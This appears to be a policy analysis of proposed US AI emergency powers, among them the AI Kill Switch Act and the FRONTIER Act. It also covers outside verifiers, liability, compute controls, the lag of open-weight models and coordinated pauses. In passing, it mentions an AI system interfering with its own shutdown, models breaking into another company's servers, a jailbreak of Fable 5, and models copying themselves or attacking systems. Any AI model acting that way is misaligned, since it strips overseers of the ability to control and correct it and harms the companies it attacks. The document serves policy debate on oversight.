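Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that in June the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency power, which it would exercise through its cybersecurity agency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer customers an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop the system from answering and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers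 to an older version. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, so companies can already shut a system down, and the milder measures would be the more useful addition.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets the department issue an order only after it determines that a "covered incident" has happened. Examples include a system that interferes with its own shutdown, or unintended behavior that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

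The jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have qualified, because nobody had shown that it led to any harm. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified either. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI had never offered its prototype to customers. OpenAI's critics could answer that the incident no longer counted as structured testing once the models broke into another company's servers.

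Another part of the definition is too broad. A system counts as out of control if, outside testing, it pursues any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could include fairly ordinary malfunctions, so a hostile official might find grounds for an order against almost any company.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A staff shortage would therefore help keep a model offline, whereas under OpenAI's deadline rule it would allow the model's release. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

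Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for disobeying an order is $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could also get up to 10 years in prison. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $110 million a day, so it might pay either fine and keep selling, but its executives would probably worry more about prison.

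The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would override other laws' emergency powers over the same kind of risk unless those laws expressly referred to it, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't.

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes an August interview in which Lieu said he wanted his bill passed before the end of the year. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

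The next Congress may want something stronger. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects it to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He wrote the day after the election, when it seemed Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto favors light regulation. Hashim considers it possible that Trump would sign a strong bill after losing so badly, but his signature is far from certain.

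### What the Constitution allows

Any power to stop a release could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it also protects model weights. The argument for protecting weights is weakened because people can't read ideas from a file of billions of numbers, but it has some support because researchers publish weights to share their work.

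If weights count as speech, an order not to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The government would therefore need strong evidence about the particular model and a good answer to the argument that similar weights were already public.

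Closed models are easier to regulate. The government can argue it is restricting what a service does, such as writing working attack code, rather than the opinions it expresses. Courts tend to accept such rules if they serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. An order that made a model answer political questions differently would be much harder to defend.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. If judges applied the same standard to AI models, they could strike down the FRONTIER Act's 45-day period without ordinary court review. The bill lets companies argue that the emergency power is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that they could challenge a particular provisional order. Earlier court review would make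 the power harder to abuse and more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

### Outside verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and it would report at least every six months. It would cover internal use as well as released models. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, which would give officials far better information than they had in June.

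The verifier would judge whether a company's plan is good enough, unlike an auditor who only checks whether the company follows it. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the economists' expected value test, and it has the same problems. A verifier who expected enormous benefits could approve an enormous risk, and the bill counts a model's total benefits rather than only those its release would add.

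Developers could also ignore the advice. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, provide access or file the required responses, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation. The Commerce Department could fill part of this gap through its rules. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote on December 1 that she was updating the bill so that the government could order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce the risk enough. She would also place evaluators inside the largest labs and require developers to report near misses.

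Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so lenient verifiers might attract more business. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules, and verifiers who break them could lose their licenses. But verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits, even after a disaster, so the department that licenses them would be the main check on their behavior. If that department is short of staff, it may not notice a weak verifier until something goes wrong.

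Khan asks why the government should build a new private industry to inspect about five frontier labs when its own staff could do the work. Government inspectors could use classified information and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they inspect. This would be the better arrangement if CAISI had enough people, but it doesn't on its current budget, and private verifiers can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. An administration would also find private verifiers harder to pressure, although it could still threaten their licenses.

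### Liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under ordinary state law, such as the law of negligence. These lawsuits need no new agency, and a judge with no stake in the AI race decides them. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker.

The OpenAI blueprint says that developers should remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because it doesn't say how careful a company must be or whether following the federal rules would protect it in court. Congress could go further with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Hashim thinks strict liability may now be under discussion. It would help most with medium-sized harms, which companies can afford to pay for.

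Compulsory insurance could provide more money for victims when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. A similar rule for AI would make developers watch one another more closely, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. Insurers could also charge less to developers with good safeguards, which would reward safety without officials having to set the price.

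Cover of that size would still pay for only a tiny share of the damage from a catastrophe. The release described earlier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion in damage, so its expected damage was $20 billion. An insurer that covered only the first $20 billion of losses would expect to pay $20 million. It would charge at least that much, but a premium near that minimum would reflect only about a thousandth of the expected damage. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Some might refuse to sell the cover, and if they all did, a law requiring it would in effect ban the release.

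### Computing power and government contracts

Governments can measure computing power more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. Officials can check how many chips a company buys and how much electricity a data center uses without understanding the model it trains. They could require companies to accept outside tests and secure their model weights before buying or renting large numbers of chips.

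The federal government controls chip exports and can set terms for data centers on federal land, but it would probably need a new statute to set such conditions on training nationwide. These conditions would mainly affect whether a company trains its next model, because using a model it has already trained takes much less computing power. A cap on one project could also shift chips to another, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra.

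Local governments already have some of this power. In November, voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one, according to Trahan. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. These measures could slow AI more than any safety law in force, but they weren't designed to reduce catastrophic risk. They would limit careful and careless developers equally, and might just push construction elsewhere.

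Officials could act soonest through purchasing. An agency can use a contract to require a supplier to share its models early, report serious incidents and accept outside tests of its internal systems. Khan notes that the OpenAI blueprint includes a requirement of this kind for federal purchases. A company that doesn't need the contract can refuse, and the contract wouldn't necessarily delay the company's public release. But large developers want the government as a customer, and they would find a common set of terms hard to resist.

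The same power can work against safety, as the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use showed. If governments published the terms and applied them to every supplier, such pressure would be more visible, at least outside classified contracts.

### What could work within a year

Several steps need no new regulatory law. The White House could publish the less sensitive parts of its testing framework. Agencies could add safety terms to new contracts, and CAISI could resume publishing its findings. Congress could increase CAISI's budget through an ordinary spending bill. Hiring new staff and getting them security clearances takes months, so even funding approved in January might not produce many more tests before the autumn.

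An emergency power needs a statute but not a large new institution. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form on March 31, 2027, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Detailed rules for safety frameworks and verifiers would be due in late September, and companies would have to publish their frameworks in March 2028. If the Commerce Department licensed its first verifier as soon as the rules were ready, developers would have until September 2028 to hire one.

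That schedule could leave a gap, because the bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the same areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If those laws stopped applying when the bill passed, developers could spend a year without a binding duty to publish a framework. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal one takes effect.

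Compulsory insurance and nationwide conditions on computing power would take longer, since both need new laws and someone to check compliance. A general licensing requirement for releases should probably come last. An agency with $10 million a year and no permanent director couldn't review 19 releases a year properly, and would have to either approve models it hadn't understood or keep useful ones from the public.

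## Downloadable models, foreign rivals and proposals to slow down together

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive took Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone within hours. No government could do that to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, because people can download its weights and keep copies on computers that neither Moonshot nor any one government controls. A country that delays its own companies' models therefore gains time only until someone else publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things.

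Governments keep some power over open-weight models after release, because many users rent the largest ones from hosting firms, which can filter requests and cut off customers. One such firm, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A government can set rules for hosts in its own territory, but an attacker can use a host elsewhere or buy the hardware to run the model. The open-weight model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Hobbyists can't afford that much memory, but an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group can.

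### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mozilla estimated a gap of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Zhang cites an older Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year.

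These figures differ partly because Raschka compares general benchmark scores, while Epoch AI's October figure covers only hacking. Epoch AI also published its figure a week before K3.1 Pro appeared, so the figure doesn't include that model. A new measurement might find a smaller gap in hacking. That gap might still be larger than the general one, because Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

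The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to judge old and new models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. If open and closed models both pass nearly every question on an old test, the gap looks smaller than it is. Open models can also nearly match closed ones in one dangerous skill while trailing by months in general. Zhang notes that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical troubleshooting in biology before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models.

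Even the 93-day figure may overstate how long an open equivalent took to arrive. Counting back from December 3, 93 days gives September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and 177 days gives June 9, when it released Fable 5. If Raschka matched the open models with those two, the 93 days are the age of the closed model that K3.1 Pro has caught up with, and the figure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Someone planning a delay needs the time between the closed release and the open one. Moonshot promised the weights by November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

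### How the lag limits a delay

Suppose an American company delays releasing a finished model by D days, and comparable weights become available to download after L days. Defenders have D or L days, whichever is shorter, to prepare before attackers get such a model. After day L, attackers have an equivalent model, so each further day of delay mainly keeps honest users waiting.

| Length of the delay | Protected days if L = 64 | If L = 93 | If L = 200 (about six and a half months) |
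|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 days | 64 | 90 | 90 |
| 168 days | 64 | 93 | 168 |
| One year | 64 | 93 | 200 |

With a general lag of three months, delaying a release is useful for about three months at most. The 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues found best in their game exceeds that limit, but it fits within Epoch AI's gap for hacking, which is more relevant to a model like Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. If a gap of six to seven months also applies to restricted models, downloadable models with similar hacking skills would have appeared between early October and early November. Anthropic's restrictions on the unfiltered Mythos models would then protect people only from abilities added since April.

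A delay shorter than the lag can still be worth having. Let b be the value of a protected day and c the cost of a day's wait. The delay is worthwhile if

b × min(D, L) > c × D

If the delay is no longer than the lag, delaying is worthwhile whenever the benefit of a protected day exceeds the loss from a day of waiting, with or without foreign rivals. With a lag of 93 days and a delay of 180, the benefit has to be nearly twice the loss. In Landolt and colleagues' game, defenders with a Mythos-level model need about ten weeks to ship a patch. A 93-day lag would leave another three weeks, enough for about a third of users to install it.

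Some work done during a delay also keeps its value after day L. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that postponing Anthropic's next training run helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those repairs remain useful after a competitor releases an open model, but better filters lose much of their benefit because people who want to avoid them can switch to that model.

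### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

K3's release caused anxiety in Silicon Valley. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that analysts thought it could narrow China's gap with the United States within "weeks". Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, against 53 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use.

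Moonshot faces a disputed American accusation that it copied K3 from a US model. If it did, it probably used distillation, which means training on another model's answers. The dispute bears on when the lag begins, because a company can't distill a model it can't query. If K3 depended heavily on American answers, holding back the next American model would hold Moonshot back too, and a long delay could protect people for as long as it lasted. If Moonshot relied on its own research, its next model will arrive on schedule whatever American companies do.

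Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A company can do this without any American model, though it might also use one to write or grade the tasks. K3 could easily have benefited from both reinforcement learning and distillation. American developers can try to block distillation, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, without first determining whether K3 was trained that way.

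The Chinese government could limit the release of Chinese weights much more effectively than the United States can, and it was reportedly considering such limits. If it adopted any, they did not prevent the release of the country's most capable open model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on November 4, and a month later Raschka was ranking it as an open-weight model.

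Moonshot voluntarily offered K3.1 Pro through its own service before releasing the weights, and it weakened the model's hacking ability. Tse and colleagues warn that people can undo such a change by retraining an open model and then share the altered version, so this precaution gives less protection than it would for a closed model. They recommend that developers of open models set lower thresholds than developers of closed ones, because a closed model's filters can reduce some of the risk.

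### What people gain from open weights

A government that banned open weights to protect its delays would give up a lot. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires direct access to the parameters, which a hosted service doesn't provide. Hospitals can run an open model on their own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Developers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, and security teams can use one without needing permission from an American company or the US government. ENISA's loss of access to Mythos in June shows why European agencies might want that independence.

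Much of this benefit also comes from models well below the frontier. A small model running on a hospital's server doesn't need to be better than nearly all human experts at writing exploits. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their framework to open models that approach or match the frontier in risky areas. A rule with the same scope would not apply to most open models.

Their framework leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right for today's models, but open release can't be undone, so the decision should make some allowance for future ones. If a closed model starts copying itself or attacking other systems, its developer can at least try to shut it down. Shutting down an open model would take thousands of people, including some who might not want to do it.

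### Companies ask for a common limit

Companies and governments could make a delay useful for longer by delaying together. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause and notify other developers, who would pause related work until they had adequate precautions in place.

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within hours. The signatories ask the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. They do not call for an immediate slowdown, so people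 who disagree about the present danger could all sign. The number of signatures is good evidence that staff want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

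The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. No new law had followed by November 30, when several of the same leaders called for limits again. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column published two days later, summarizes what they wanted:

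- Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block training or release. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next.
- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.
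- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It proposes a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people, while Amodei's pause concerns how quickly one model leads to another. A company could respect OpenAI's limit for years without slowing down if the first threshold were high enough.

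### What a 90-day pause would achieve

Amodei's waiting period would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A developer could not use such a model to improve later models until the period ended, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The rule doesn't by itself delay public release, so a company could sell a model on the first day but would have to keep it out of its own capabilities research until the ninetieth day.

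In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much such a rule would slow AI progress. The estimates are medians from an AI Futures Project model, with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
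| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the model used for that estimate, postponing Anthropic's next training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Even so, the longer period, though less dramatic, would slow AI more than the postponement if Anthropic kept to it.

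A pause also uses up some of a country's lead. The 3.5 to 5 months in the table are longer than the 93 days between K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, so a foreign rival working at full speed might in principle catch up. The comparison is rough, because a lead on benchmarks isn't the same as a lead in automating research, which takes far more computing power than running a finished model. The United States restricts China's supply of chips, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while companies slow down.

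### Who would check

Competitors have little reason to trust a company's promise to wait if they can't see whether the company keeps it. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether safety practices work as the company describes, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

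Verifying a 90-day wait would require knowing when training ended and which model each research team used each day. Computer logs can supply most of that information. Deciding what counts as a breach is harder. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a data center's software is slightly speeding up development of the next model, and safety research can produce methods that make models more capable. A company could also divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. Five successive 10% improvements would make a model 61% better by whatever measure the rule uses.

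Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. He thinks governments should have the power to block particular models, but worries that those decisions will always involve contested judgments because the risks are so hard to assess. Inspectors could partly verify a limit on computing power by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but they would still need some access to the software to tell research from ordinary service to customers.

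Verification between countries is the least developed part. Anthropic had suggested in June that treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles might serve as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Missiles are large and hard to copy. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so inspectors would have to watch the data centers that train and run models instead. (The treaty also shows that verification doesn't make an agreement permanent. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.)

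Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings after an accident, but it relies on each side to report honestly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US-China talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Preparation makes sense even for people who doubt that China would agree, because it takes time and doesn't require either government to slow anything down.

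### What the critics answer

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs while companies with many small custom models can't. This is a serious objection to audits and embedded evaluators, which may cost a small lab nearly as much as a large one. It applies poorly to the waiting period, which would fall hardest on the companies with the most advanced models and wouldn't delay a firm that adapts a small model for its own accounting department. Congress could also exempt such a firm from the other duties.

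Other critics ask why the companies don't stop. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June call for a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't consider the call genuine. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't settle whether the call was sincere, because warning that AI may need to slow down could either put off investors or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

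In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait Anthropic has offered. He optimistically supposes that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

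Amodei replies that only a law can make every company comply. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14-day wait he adopted and the 60 to 90 days he recommends to pressure from investors. These reasons explain why Anthropic won't stop alone, but not why it chose 14 days instead of, say, 30. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. He has also said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

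Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Amodei's underlying strategy, a "race to the top" in which Amodei hopes a leading company with good practices will pull its competitors up. Mowshowitz argues that a company has to race toward superintelligence to lead in this way, which makes others race harder too. But he supports much of Amodei's legislative program, including the view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. OpenAI's June blueprint and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead override state rules.

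Even people who want a slowdown disagree about the objection over China. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The Toda Peace Institute objects that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that a group of democracies wrote without them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

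Amodei's own figures give some support to Lifland. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, which is about four to eight times the 93-day gap. American companies could gain a few months by slowing down together, and more if chip controls hold their rivals back. To gain the full year or two, they would probably need Moonshot and DeepSeek to slow down too.
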